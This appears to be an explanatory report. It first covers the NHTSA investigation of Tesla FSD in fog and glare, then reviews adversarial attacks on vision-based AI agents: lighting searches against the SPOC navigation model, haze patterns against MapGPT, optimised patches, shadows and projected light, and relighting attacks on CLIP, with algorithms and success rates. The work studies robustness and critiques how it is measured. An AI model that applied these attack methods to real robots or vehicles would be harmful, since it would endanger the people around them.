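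In Question 4, NHTSA asks for emails, test records and technical reports related to "Radar Saves Us", a document Tesla submitted earlier in the investigation. NHTSA writes that the document appears particularly relevant to design changes in the degradation detector and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) interprets the request as aimed at Tesla's decision to remove radar. The document's title doesn't show whether it contains test results, a case for a design or something else, so the title isn't evidence that radar would have prevented any of the crashes.

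Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but on 6 August NHTSA extended the deadline for eight of the questions to 23 September (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The eight include the questions on "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes and photon counting. Answers on alert timing and the change of colour were still due on 12 August. At that stage NHTSA was still gathering evidence and had not concluded that FSD has a defect.

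The public may never read much of what Tesla submits. In *Request for Confidential Treatment*, a March 2026 letter about eight reported incidents, Tesla argues that disclosure would reveal how its software works and help competitors. A federal judge accepted a similar argument the next month. According to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026), the ruling treats crash narratives and software versions as confidential. Without these details, outsiders can't easily tell which crashes happened in fog or which cars had the update.

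### Tesla's case for cameras alone

In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla described a breakthrough in "direct photon-counting" that, according to NHTSA's summary, eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The name suggests software that uses the sensor's raw readings instead of a finished picture. That could help, because a 12-bit reading has 4,096 levels, and converting it to an ordinary 256-level image can turn different bright tones into the same white. But raw readings can't restore detail in a pixel that was already saturated, and they don't remove the effects of fog or dust. More than a year after the call, NHTSA was still asking Tesla for a technical description, test results and a list of the cars that have the feature.

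A second argument is that more sensors can make a system worse. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes a post in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduced SNR", the signal-to-noise ratio. Conflicting readings are a real difficulty. If the radar indicates an obstacle under a bridge and the camera shows a clear road, the car's software has to choose between them. Choosing the radar can cause needless braking, but the radar is useless if the software always chooses the camera.

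Whether radar adds more noise than information depends on how the software combines the two. Suppose a camera measures the distance to a car ahead with a typical error of 1 metre, and a radar does so with an independent error of 3 metres. A plain average has an error of

√(1² + 3²) / 2 = 1.6 metres

which is worse than the camera alone. Weighting each reading by the inverse of its squared error gives the camera 90% of the weight and the radar 10%, and the error falls to 0.95 metres. With correct weights and independent errors, the second sensor never makes the estimate worse.

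But the correct weights change with the weather. If fog raises the camera's error to 10 metres, the old weights produce an error of 9 metres, while the correct weights for fog would produce 2.9. The software can switch weights only if it detects that the camera has become unreliable. A car with radar therefore also needs to detect when a sensor has degraded, and Musk's argument is strongest against systems that can't. His argument is not a reason to think that a camera alone does better in fog.

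Tesla also points to its overall safety record. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) gives the company's figures for the distance driven between major collisions, those in which an airbag deployed.

| Vehicles | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Teslas with FSD switched on | 5.1 to 5.7 million |
| Teslas driven manually, with active safety features | about 2.1 million |
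| US average, as Tesla estimates it | about 699,000 |

The comparison with the US average, roughly seven to one, also reflects differences between Teslas and older cars. Comparing FSD with manually driven Teslas is fairer and still favours FSD by about 2.4 to 2.7 times. In five European countries, Tesla reports 4.1 times fewer collisions with FSD than with manual driving, over more than 100 million kilometres.

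These figures measure FSD together with a supervising driver, who may prevent many of its crashes. They also make FSD look safer than it is when drivers switch it off in fog, because the most dangerous miles then count as manual driving.

Above all, the figures combine driving in all weather. Take an invented case in which manual driving is equally risky in all weather and 1% of the distance has very poor visibility. In clear conditions FSD crashes 0.3 times as often as a human driver, but in poor visibility it crashes ten times as often. Its overall crash rate is

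0.99 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.40

of the human rate, or 2.5 times fewer crashes. A figure like Tesla's is therefore compatible with excellent performance in fog and with dreadful performance in fog. Only crash rates separated by visibility could tell them apart.

### Night tests and human drivers

A camera system that only matched human eyesight would miss many people in the dark. This weakens another argument in Musk's post, that cameras and neural networks should be enough because people drive with eyes and brains. In *Limitations in Drivers' Ability to Recognize Pedestrians at Night*, Wood, Tyrrell and Carberry (2005) had 20 drivers follow a closed circuit and respond when they recognised a pedestrian. With dipped headlights and glare, the drivers recognised only 5% of pedestrians in black clothing. They recognised every pedestrian when there was no glare and reflective strips marked the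 pedestrians' moving limbs.

Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, used crash records to study automatic emergency braking, which brakes when it detects an imminent collision. In *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk* (2022), Cicchino found that cars whose system could detect pedestrians had 25 to 27% fewer pedestrian crashes overall than cars without one, but found no evidence of a benefit on dark roads without street lighting. People were driving the cars in both groups, so the result means that the systems added little to what a driver could do on those roads, not that they performed worse than a driver.

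Systems also differ greatly. In night-time track tests published by the IIHS in January 2025, three cars approached a pedestrian dummy at 40 kilometres per hour. A Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of runs and a Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while a Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one. In some runs the dummy wore reflective clothing, which helps human drivers see pedestrians but did not make the Honda or the Mazda less likely to hit it.

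This result gives Tesla's position some support, because the Subaru relied on a pair of cameras while the other two cars combined a camera with radar. Radar evidently doesn't guarantee good braking. But the cars' software also differed, and the air was clear, so the test can't show which sensors work best in fog. The test also had no low sun or oncoming headlights, so there is no comparable figure for these cars in glare, one of the main conditions in the Tesla investigation.

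### Why nine crashes do not give a failure rate

Calculating how often FSD's degradation detection fails requires knowing how many times the view became dangerously poor while FSD was on. Nobody outside Tesla knows that number, and Tesla may not know it either, since a system that fails to recognise a poor view doesn't record one. Dividing nine crashes by 3.2 million vehicles gives about three per million, but this isn't the rate at which warnings fail, because many of those cars may never have been driven in dense fog or dust with FSD on.

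The number of failures is also uncertain. US rules require manufacturers to report crashes in which driver assistance was on within 30 seconds of impact, but a missed warning that doesn't lead to a crash produces no such report. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting even of crashes. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* explains that the redacted public reports can hide whether a car was using FSD or Tesla's simpler Autopilot.

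Crash records also overrepresent failed warnings, because a driver who gets a timely alert usually avoids the crash. A hypothetical example with two detectors shows how little these records can reveal. Each detector encounters 10,000 dangerously poor views.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detections | 100 (1%) | 5,000 (50%) |
| Missed detections that end in a crash | 9% | 0.18% |
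| Crashes | 9 | 9 |
| Crashes without a timely warning | 9 | 9 |

Both detectors leave a record of nine crashes without a timely warning, even though one is fifty times better than the other. The investigation is good evidence that such failures happen on public roads in fairly common conditions, and one death is reason enough to look for the cause. To measure how often the failures happen, someone would have to drive the cars repeatedly into fog, dust and glare of known severity and record every alert, including those on runs that end safely.

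## Searching for room lighting that makes a robot fail

Li and colleagues tested the navigation model SPOC at 21 fixed brightness levels, then wrote a program that searches for a lamp setting at which a particular episode fails. They published the method, called Indoor Lighting-based Attack, in November 2025, and it appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026.

The attack runs in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished homes. The attacker controls a single lamp that lights the whole home. They know where the goal is and receive the robot's position and heading, but have no access to the internals of the navigation model. In static mode, the lamp keeps the same brightness throughout an episode. In dynamic mode, it switches on and off while the robot moves.

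### Static mode

The program first runs the episode in normal light. If the robot fails, there is nothing to attack and the program stops. Otherwise it starts a series of rounds. In each round, the robot attempts the whole episode twice, once with the lamp a step brighter than the current setting and once with it a step darker. If the robot fails either time, the program reports that setting and stops. If it succeeds both times, the program gives each route a score:

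J = Σ (t / T) · d_t

Here T is the number of steps in the route and d_t is the straight-line distance to the goal at step t. Later steps count more, because a robot can often correct an early deviation but not a late one. The program usually moves to the setting with the higher score, but occasionally picks the lower-scoring one to avoid getting stuck.

In this invented example, normal brightness is 1.00 and the step is 0.05.

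| Brightness | Distance to the goal at each step | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 4.0, 3.0, 1.5, 0.5 m | 0.25 × 4.0 + 0.5 × 3.0 + 0.75 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 4.1 |
| 0.95 | 4.0, 3.5, 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 m | 0.2 × 4.0 + 0.4 × 3.5 + 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 5.4 |

The robot arrives both times but takes longer at 0.95, so the program moves there. The next round compares 0.90 with 1.00.

But 1.00 is the normal brightness, at which the robot has already succeeded. SPOC's movements are partly random, so it may fail on a second attempt in the same light. The program would then report normal brightness as the harmful setting and count the attack as successful.

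### Dynamic mode

The dynamic mode uses the brightness from the static search as its "on" level and zero as its "off" level. Before each step, the program works out what the robot would do next with the lamp as it is, and what it would do with the lamp switched. For each case it calculates the heading error β, the angle between the robot's heading and a straight line to the goal. It switches the lamp if

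β(switched) > β(unchanged)

Suppose the goal is 4 metres due north and the robot faces 20 degrees east of north (again, the numbers are invented). With the lamp on, the model would turn the robot 15 degrees to the left, which leaves an error of 5 degrees. With the lamp off, it would drive 25 centimetres forward, and the error would grow to 21.3 degrees. The program therefore switches the lamp off and repeats the comparison at the next step.

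The straight line can pass through walls. If the only door is behind the robot, a switch that makes the robot turn towards the door increases the heading error but helps the robot.

This lookahead is easy only in a simulator, which can show the model the same moment under two different lighting conditions. In a real home, the attacker would need a copy of the navigation model and an accurate simulation of the room.

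### Results on SPOC and FLaRe

Li and colleagues attacked SPOC and FLaRe, a version of SPOC trained further by trial and error. The robot attempted 200 episodes of object navigation, 200 of Fetch, which also required picking the object up, and 172 of RoomVisit, which required entering every room. For comparison, the team also tried one random brightness per episode and a search over wall textures. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

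| Model and task | One random brightness | Texture search | Static search | Static search and switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC, object navigation | 23.23 | 54.90 | 60.38 | 96.23 |
| SPOC, Fetch | 75.00 | 87.50 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| SPOC, RoomVisit | 23.75 | 50.62 | 52.44 | 70.73 |
| FLaRe, object navigation | 12.20 | 37.57 | 47.27 | 52.73 |
| FLaRe, Fetch | 17.27 | 53.98 | 68.81 | 93.58 |
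| FLaRe, RoomVisit | 15.08 | 45.53 | 57.48 | 74.80 |

The 60.38% for SPOC's object navigation is slightly inflated, because the team tried nine combinations of step size and brightness range on these episodes and adopted the one with the highest score. The average of the nine was 55.9%. The lead over the texture search is also less than one standard error.

### The repeated-tries problem

The random baseline gets one attempt per episode. The static search gets two in every round and stops at the first failure, so it would find more failures even if brightness had no effect. If a robot fails by chance in 10% of runs, the probability of at least one failure in ten independent runs is

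1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

Five rounds of the static search are enough for ten runs, so a program that just repeated each episode in normal light could, in principle, match the 60.38%.

The 65% figure assumes that every episode is equally likely to fail by chance, which gives the highest possible figure for an average failure rate of 10%. If instead four fifths of the episodes always succeed and the rest fail half the time, the average is still 10%, but ten runs produce a failure in only about 20% of episodes. Chance can therefore explain more or less of the static result depending on how many episodes are borderline.

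Li and colleagues don't report how many rounds they allowed. They didn't repeat episodes in unchanged light or give the random baseline an equal number of attempts. Their CVPR abstract describes the same two modes, two models and three tasks, and mentions no such controls.

A small experiment with a real robot arm shows how common chance failures can be. In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (Cowling, 2026), the arm had to put a green ball in a basket from ten starting positions. Through an operator error, one control model ran twice in similar dim light, ten minutes apart. It succeeded seven times out of ten in each run, but the outcomes matched at only six positions, so two positions must have gone from success to failure and two from failure to success. If the second run were counted as a lighting attack, the attack would have succeeded in two of seven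 cases, or 29%, although nothing had changed except the light level, by a few lux.

In the main experiment, four models succeeded in 20 of 40 runs at about 519 lux and in 19 of 40 at about 45 lux. The outcomes matched in 29 of the 40 pairs. Six of the others changed from success to failure, and five changed from failure to success. Dimming therefore had an attack success rate of 6/20, or 30%, although overall success barely changed. We can't estimate a chance rate for SPOC from ten or twenty runs with an arm, but these runs show that chance alone can produce a rate as high as the random baseline's 23%.

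### An estimate for SPOC

The published percentages allow a rough estimate of how often SPOC fails by chance. The random baseline's 23.23% fits 23 failures among 99 episodes that had succeeded in normal light. The texture search's 54.90% fits 56 out of 102, and the static search's 60.38% fits 64 out of 106. These differing totals suggest that SPOC did not behave identically each time it ran the same 200 episodes in the same normal light.

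If episode i succeeds with probability p_i, the number of successes in one pass through all the episodes has the variance

Σ p_i · (1 − p_i)

The expected number of episodes that succeed in one pass and fail in the next equals the same sum, so the variation between passes estimates how many attacks would succeed even if the light did not change.

The two baselines and the nine versions of the static search give eleven success totals, all between about 99 and 106, with a variance of roughly 8.5. That variance implies that about 8.5 of the roughly 103 successes, or 8%, would become failures on a second attempt in normal light. With only eleven totals, the 95% interval is wide, from about 4% to 25%. The estimate assumes that each total comes from a fresh set of runs and that crashed simulations cause none of the differences.

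At a failure rate of 8% per run, chance alone could make up to 57% of episodes fail at least once in ten runs, and up to 81% in twenty. The true figures are probably lower, because some episodes are easier than others.

The results for different step sizes also suggest that many failures came from repeated tries. With steps of 0.01, twenty rounds can move the brightness by at most 0.20 from its starting value, yet the attack success rate was still 51 to 54%. A single random brightness from the whole range, usually a much larger change, succeeded only 23% of the time. SPOC may be so sensitive that even a tiny change in the image sends it along a different route. In that case, each new brightness gives it another random chance to fail, and the setting that the program reports isn't especially dangerous.

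The choice of score made little difference either. For SPOC's RoomVisit, the attack success rate was 52.44% with the time-weighted score, 47.50% with equal weights and 51.28% with only the final distance. If the search succeeded because the score guided it carefully, a cruder score should have lowered the success rate more. The time-weighted score had the highest success rate in every comparison that wasn't tied at 100%, so it may help slightly.

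SPOC's results on Fetch are the hardest to interpret. The round percentages suggest that it seldom completed this task in normal light. For example, 75.00% could mean that it failed 21 of the 28 episodes it had completed in normal light. When a robot rarely succeeds, many of its successes are luck. If SPOC had a 20% chance of success in every episode, it would fail 80% of the episodes it had completed when it tried them again, whatever the lighting.

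Running the robot ten more times at each brightness the search reports would directly test whether the lighting caused the failure. The robot would keep failing if the lighting was the cause, and would mostly succeed if the first failure was due to chance.

### How much the switching adds

Switching the lamp many times has an effect that chance can't easily explain. These are the results for SPOC's object navigation, with counts that assume 106 successes in normal light.

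| Lighting | Failures | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Static search alone | 64 | 60.38% |
| With one timed switch | 67 | 63.21% |
| With two timed switches | 67 | 63.21% |
| With three timed switches | 69 | 65.09% |
| With many switches at random moments | 91 | 85.85% |
| With many timed switches | 102 | 96.23% |

The dynamic attack seems to keep the failures from the static search and add new ones. For SPOC's Fetch, where the static search had already made every episode fail, the average episode length is the same to two decimal places with and without switching, as expected if no episodes were left to rerun.

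It is therefore most useful to compare results on the 42 episodes that survived the static search. One timed switch made three of them fail, or 7%, about as many as might fail on a second attempt in unchanged light. Many switches at random moments made 27 fail, or 64%. If each episode ran once with random switching, chance would account for only about three of the 27.

Timing accounts for the remaining 11 failures, but the light may not have caused all of them. The program may sample one possible movement for each lamp state, pick the state with the worse movement, and have the robot carry out that movement. This would steer the robot off course even if the light had no effect. Li and colleagues don't specify whether the model samples a new movement after the switch. Random switching avoids this problem, so it's better evidence that changing light disrupts SPOC.

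Timing the switches mattered much more in some tasks than in others. In SPOC's RoomVisit, timed switching caused 58 failures out of 82, compared with 57 for random switching. In FLaRe's Fetch, it caused 102 failures out of 109, compared with 81 for random switching. FLaRe's object navigation largely withstood both, and timed switching caused failures in only 9 of the 87 episodes that had survived the static search.

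The sudden changes in brightness are probably a better explanation than darkness for why switching the lamp on and off makes SPOC fail. SPOC chooses each movement from all its images so far, and a sudden change in brightness makes consecutive images of the same room differ in a way that the robot's own motion wouldn't cause. SPOC could usually cope with the lamp off, presumably because the simulated rooms had some other light. The steady-light test of 200 episodes included the same "off" level of zero as its lowest setting, and its best and worst settings differed by less than ten percentage points. A run with the same number of dark images in one unbroken stretch would help to test whether the changes matter more than the darkness.

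### How much of the ten-point spread is chance?

That steady-light test motivated the attack. Even if brightness had no effect, the expected gap between the highest and lowest results across 21 brightness settings would be about 3.8 standard errors. For 200 independent searches, the standard error is 3.5 points, so the expected gap would be about 13 points, which is more than Li and colleagues observed.

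Because they reused the same episodes, however, only SPOC's own randomness matters. The estimated variance of 8.5 gives a standard deviation of 2.9 episodes, or 1.5 percentage points. The expected gap is then 5.5 points, though at the upper end of the uncertainty interval it would be nearly ten.

Chance probably explains about half of the spread, and it could explain nearly all of it. If it explains about half, the choice of steady brightness typically shifts SPOC's success rate by only about 2 percentage points.

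Another test in the same family of simulated homes found that lighting had a similarly small effect. Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026), in *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, trained eight types of agent in five houses, then changed one visual feature at a time while keeping the floor plan, goal and starting positions the same. New lighting lowered the average success rate from 94% to 92%, while new wall, floor and ceiling materials lowered it to 66%.

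The test was easier than SPOC's because each agent already knew its house, always had the same goal and didn't have to issue a stop command. The researchers also didn't search for the worst lighting, so their results show that an ordinary change of light can be nearly harmless but don't rule out harmful settings.

Repeated tests of the same agent can disagree. In one house with all the visual changes combined, an agent's success rate ranged from 38% to 50% across three evaluations. Most of the simpler agents were much more consistent, and their average success rates over the five houses differed by at most 2 percentage points between evaluations. Researchers therefore have to measure how often the agent under attack fails by chance, rather than use the rate from a similar agent.

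### AdvNav and the value of equal budgets

Giving every search the same number of attempts limits how much of a result could be due to chance. Li and Jiang (2026) did this in *AdvNav* with a different kind of visual disturbance. Their program lays a smooth pattern of lighter and darker patches, similar to haze or dust on a lens, over every image the robot receives. It then changes the pattern's strength and shape to make the robot fail.

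The program tries up to ten patterns per round for up to 20 rounds. An attack took 6.77 rounds on average, or about 68 attempts at the same route. To choose between patterns, it uses the final results and also a score for each movement:

R = Σ (z_wrong − z_right)

where z_right is the probability that the model assigns to the correct movement and z_wrong the probability of the likeliest wrong one. Suppose a pattern changes these from 0.60 and 0.30 to 0.50 and 0.45. The robot still chooses correctly, but the step's contribution to the score rises from −0.30 to −0.05, so the program can tell that it's getting closer to a failure. The probabilities are a strong requirement for a black-box attack, because someone who merely watches a robot can't observe them.

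The team attacked two agents that follow written directions, HAMT and MapGPT, and tested MapGPT with two general-purpose image-and-language models. One of the comparison attacks brightened or darkened the image uniformly, and another covered part of it with a black patch. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Agent | Uniform brightness | Black patch | Haze-like pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
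| HAMT | 7.67 | 38.74 | 49.70 |
| MapGPT with Qwen3-VL | 48.60 | 17.78 | 65.96 |
| MapGPT with GPT-4V | 55.26 | 27.40 | 87.30 |

Chance failures would have helped the brightness search as much as the haze search, so for HAMT they can account for at most about 8 of the haze pattern's 50 percentage points. Guiding the search also mattered here. In a smaller test on HAMT, a purely random search for patterns reached 23.40%, while the full method reached 47.87%.

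Changes in brightness hardly affected HAMT, perhaps because its image processing removes uniform shifts. But MapGPT failed far more often with the brightness search than with the black patch, so chance can't explain most of those failures. The MapGPT percentages are less precise, since they come from only 165 routes and seem to be based on different numbers of normal successes (from 90 to 107 with Qwen3-VL).

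AdvNav is weaker evidence about real haze or lamps because it adds haze and changes brightness by editing finished images, without using a lamp or camera. Its haze pattern is fixed to the image, like dirt on a lens, whereas haze in a room hides distant objects more than near ones. HAMT and MapGPT moved between fixed viewpoints in scanned buildings, so the tests did not include steering errors or collisions.

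### Real lamps and cameras

Li and colleagues report no physical test of the lighting attack either. Work on robot arms has come closer to using real light sources. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) describes a physical spotlight attack that needs no access to the model's internals.

A steady change in room light would probably affect a real camera's images less than those of a simulated camera without automatic exposure. When Cowling dimmed the room to about an eleventh of its normal light, the front camera's images became only 3% darker and the wrist camera's 19% darker. Automatic exposure is the likely reason, though Cowling didn't repeat the test with the exposure locked. The test was too small to rule out a ten-point drop in the success rate. The default static search varies the simulated lamp's brightness only from zero to 1.5, and a real camera could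 compensate for most of that range if the room had some other light.

Automatic exposure has more trouble compensating for switching, because it takes a fraction of a second to adjust. Each switch would produce a few badly exposed images and then nearly normal ones, whereas in a simulator without automatic exposure the images stay altered until the next switch. To disturb a real robot as much as the simulated one, an attacker might therefore have to switch the lamp several times a second, which people in the room would notice.

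The same model could be tested physically, since Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues (*SPOC*, 2023) ran it on a real robot without further training. The test wouldn't need the lookahead, because random switching alone caused most of the additional failures in SPOC's simulated object navigation. A lamp on a timer would be enough, with an equal number of runs in steady light for comparison.

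## Patterns, beams and shadows made to mislead a camera

An attacker who designs a pattern, object or beam to cause an error in a robot's model has more control than one limited to the light from a room lamp. The University of Exeter survey by Wang and colleagues traces such designed attacks to 2017, when researchers made image patches that could mislead a classifier in any scene. A year later, others altered stop signs so that a detector misclassified them. In 2020, an early attack on navigating agents changed the textures and shapes of objects around them. Most of this research measures errors on images, and only a few experiments let those errors affect how a real or simulated machine moves.

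### A patch on the object a robot is looking for

Chen, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation*, attached a patch to the object that a simulated robot had to find. The robot uses an object detector, Mask R-CNN. The attackers' program has white-box access to this detector and calculates which patch colours would make it miss the object. The program then optimises the patch's opacity, making parts of it see-through so that people are less likely to notice it.

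For comparison, the team also tested an earlier attack that recolours the object's whole surface. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Target | Unaltered | Patch | Recoloured surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 |
| Plant | 93.8 | 62.5 | 37.5 |
| Toilet | 81.3 | 56.3 | 75.0 |
| Sofa | 100.0 | 78.6 | 100.0 |
| Chair | 100.0 | 83.3 | 100.0 |
| Bed | 94.1 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
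| Average | 94.9 | 72.5 | 84.4 |

The patch lowered the average success rate by 22 percentage points, but the sample is probably smaller than the 100 episodes the paper describes for each kind of object. The plant's exact success rate of 93.75% isn't possible with 100 episodes. It fits 15 successes out of 16, in which case the patch reduced the robot's successes by five. Each kind of object also appeared in only one building, so the patch's failure on the bed may be due to that bedroom rather than to beds in general.

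A robot can still reach an object that its detector misses in most images. With the patch, the detector missed the television from 98% of the viewpoints around it, compared with 19% without the patch, but the robot still reached the television in 60% of episodes. One likely reason, as in poor light, is that the robot views the television repeatedly. If the detector had a 1.65% chance of finding the television in each independent view, it would need about 55 views for a 60% chance of finding it at least once.

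The patch may also have looked different to the robot than it did during design. Chen and colleagues designed it in one rendering program and ran the robot in another, which can't display transparent materials. They ran no physical tests, so their work doesn't show how a printed patch would look to a real camera.

### Why a patch has to work from many viewpoints

A pattern designed for a single photograph may depend on details that disappear when the robot moves. The robot first sees an object from across the room and then from closer up, often at an angle. With a focal length of 600 pixels, a patch half a metre wide spans 60 pixels at five metres and 300 pixels at one metre. From 60 degrees to the side, it looks half as wide. A stripe 5 millimetres wide spans 3 pixels at one metre but 0.6 pixels at five metres, where it blends into its neighbours.

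The usual remedy is to optimise the pattern for its average effect over many views, a method known as expectation over transformation:

P* = argmax_P E_T [ L(f(T(P)), y) ]

P is the pattern, and T is a random change in how it appears, such as a different distance, angle, blur or light level. The model f receives the resulting image, y is the correct answer, and L measures how wrong the model is. E_T is the average over all the changes.

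Suppose pattern A fools a detector in every view from the front but in only 10% of views from either side, while pattern B fools it in 70% of views from all three directions. A program that scores patterns only from the front would choose A, but one that averages the three directions would choose B, because A's average is 40%.

In a white-box attack, the program renders the pattern from a sample of viewpoints and calculates how a small change in each colour would affect the error in each view. It adds up these effects, shifts every colour slightly in the direction that raises the average error, and repeats. If a detail raises the error from one side but lowers it from the other, the effects cancel out, so the pattern is gradually dominated by shapes that work in most views.

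Chen and colleagues found that a patch optimised for one viewpoint made the detector miss the television from 74% of viewpoints, while one optimised for 20 viewpoints did so from 89%. Optimising the opacity as well raised this to 98%, while a patch with random colours reached only 30%. The percentages fit a total of 121 viewpoints, so they apparently include the 20 used to design the patch, but leaving those out would lower the 89% to no less than 87%.

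The average covers only the changes the attacker thought to include. Chen and colleagues argue that rotating and resizing a flat picture doesn't capture the variety of views in navigation, so they rendered the whole object in three dimensions. Similarly, a pattern optimised under white light may fail under a warm lamp.

### A billboard that disrupts visual odometry

A patch can also target a robot's estimate of its own motion. Nemcovsky, Jacoby and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems*, placed a pattern 30 metres square on a building in a simulated city, like a huge advertisement, and had a drone's camera move past it. To give the pattern realistic lighting, they rendered each view with the square completely black and then completely white, and filled in the values between:

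I = H(P) · (I_white − I_black) + I_black

Here H(P) is the pattern as it appears from the drone's viewpoint, with values from 0 to 1. A pixel on the square might range from 30 to 230 in sunshine and from 10 to 40 at dusk, so the pattern's contrast falls from 200 levels to 30. Poor light can therefore weaken both a crafted patch and the navigation system.

The team attacked TartanVO, a neural network that estimates motion from pairs of images, and gave it the true length of each movement. The table shows the position error as a share of the distance flown when the same pattern was used for all flights.

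| Test | No pattern | Optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 10 m, flights used to design the pattern | 26% | 80% |
| Simulation, 10 m, new starting positions | 26% | 61% |
| Simulation in a closed loop, 45 m | 63% | 71% |
| Footage from a real drone, 1.56 m, new starting positions | 15% | 19% |

If every movement has the right length but its direction is off by a constant angle, an error of 26% corresponds to 15 degrees and an error of 61% to about 35 degrees. Random patterns and scrambled versions of the optimised pattern both slightly reduced the error, so the arrangement of the colours matters as well as the colours themselves.

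The pattern's effect also depends on its size. When the team shrank it from about 22% of the image to 7.5%, the error on new starting positions fell from 61% to 31%, close to the 26% without any pattern.

Only the closed-loop test let the wrong estimates steer the simulated drone. After 45 metres, the average error was about 32 metres with the pattern and 29 metres without it. With so small a difference and only ten routes, the test is weak support for the paper's warning that a patch could push a vehicle onto a collision course.

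The real footage came from a small drone in an indoor arena. The team apparently inserted the pattern into the recorded frames by computer, and the estimates didn't control the drone. The pattern added less than 7 centimetres of error over the 1.56-metre flights. Nemcovsky and colleagues also cite a 2022 attack on map-building systems, in which simple, highly textured patches in carefully chosen positions made the software treat two different places as the same one.

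Recent work on patches often concerns robot arms. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) optimises a single patch over random positions, skews and rotations. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) designs natural-looking patches that push a robot towards a movement the attacker chooses. In its black-box version, the attacker sees only the movements that the model predicts. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) reports that a patch associated with an object disrupts the robot more than a patch elsewhere on the table. An arm works in a small space that its cameras view from a limited range of positions, so a patch that works there may not work on a robot crossing a building.

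### Shadows, reflected sunlight and projected beams

Light attacks change an object's brightness without altering the object itself. The fractional change is ΔE/E, where E is the ambient light and ΔE is the light the attacker adds or, with a shadow, removes. A 500-lux beam makes a surface 21 times as bright in a 25-lux room, but only 1% brighter in 50,000-lux daylight. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) note in *When Lighting Deceives* that bright ambient light can overwhelm optical attacks.

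Shadows and reflections, by contrast, grow stronger as sunlight does. A shadow removes direct sunlight from a surface, and a flat mirror can nearly double it. An attacker who casts a shadow controls its shape and position but can only darken the surface. In *Natural Light Can Also be Dangerous*, Hsiao, Huang and colleagues (2024) note that added light is harder to simulate because it also changes how strong the colours look and produces reflections on black areas. They trained a neural network to imitate these effects on traffic signs.

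Their program then searches for a circle of light that makes a classifier misread a sign. It varies the circle's position and size, and needs only the classifier's confidence scores, not its internal parameters. With 120 tries per search, it succeeded on 61 to 82% of daytime images and 87 to 99% of night images, depending on the classifier and dataset. Forty tries were enough for 49 to 94% of images, so many different circles must have worked.

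Repeated tries don't inflate these figures as they can with SPOC, because a classifier normally gives the same answer each time it receives the same image. The search still selects harmful cases, though, so its success rate isn't the chance that an ordinary patch of sunlight will cause a misreading.

In the physical test, Hsiao and colleagues shone light on four signs on a university campus, using reflected sunlight by day and a flashlight at night. The classifier misread all four in both conditions. With only four signs, the attack's true success rate could be as low as 40%, and the team had adjusted its light simulation to each sign beforehand. Their paper opens with a car that misreads a sign because of its own headlights, but they tested neither headlights nor a moving car. A car takes many pictures of a sign as it approaches, and the test doesn't show how long the error would last.

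A projector gives an attacker the most control, because it can set the colour and brightness of each part of the beam. It can't remove light, so it can't turn a white wall black. Published attacks also use lasers. Wang and colleagues describe a 2024 laser attack as an attack on navigation agents, but Liu and colleagues list it among studies of specific tasks such as traffic-sign recognition. The physical spotlight attack by Watanabe and colleagues targets robot arms. These attacks therefore give little evidence of whether a beam can make a robot lose its way.

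### Light attacks on image-and-language models

Some navigation models use an image encoder such as CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with words. Liu and colleagues attacked four CLIP-type models with their Illumination Transformation Attack, presented at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2025. They started with 300 photographs of everyday scenes and tested whether each model could choose the right label from 80.

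The attack places three imaginary lamps in each photograph. The added light at a point z is

F(z) = Σ I_i · exp(−‖z − c_i‖² / (2r_i²))

where I_i is the brightness of lamp i, c_i its position in the picture and r_i the width of its glow. A generative image model redraws the photograph in this light. An evolutionary search then adjusts the lamps to lower the model's confidence in the correct label, with penalties for changing the picture's appearance too much and for placing the lamps too close together.

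In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) added a single coloured triangle of light to the same photographs. Their search adjusts nine numbers that set the triangle's position, size, shape and colour. The triangle can cover at most about 5% of a square picture. The table shows the percentage of correct labels in both teams' results.

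| Lighting | OpenCLIP | Meta-CLIP | EVA-CLIP | OpenAI CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 97 | 98 | 98 | 93 |
| Light spot, Hsiao's method | 94 | 97 | 97 | 93 |
| Optimised shadow | 84 | 82 | 95 | 79 |
| Random relighting | 71 | 81 | 93 | 67 |
| Optimised relighting | 46 | 64 | 84 | 51 |
| Optimised coloured triangle | 29 | 23 | 36 | 11 |

Hsiao's method misled the traffic-sign classifiers in most cases but hardly affected larger models that recognise everyday objects. Results on a small sign classifier are therefore a poor guide to how the larger models will perform.

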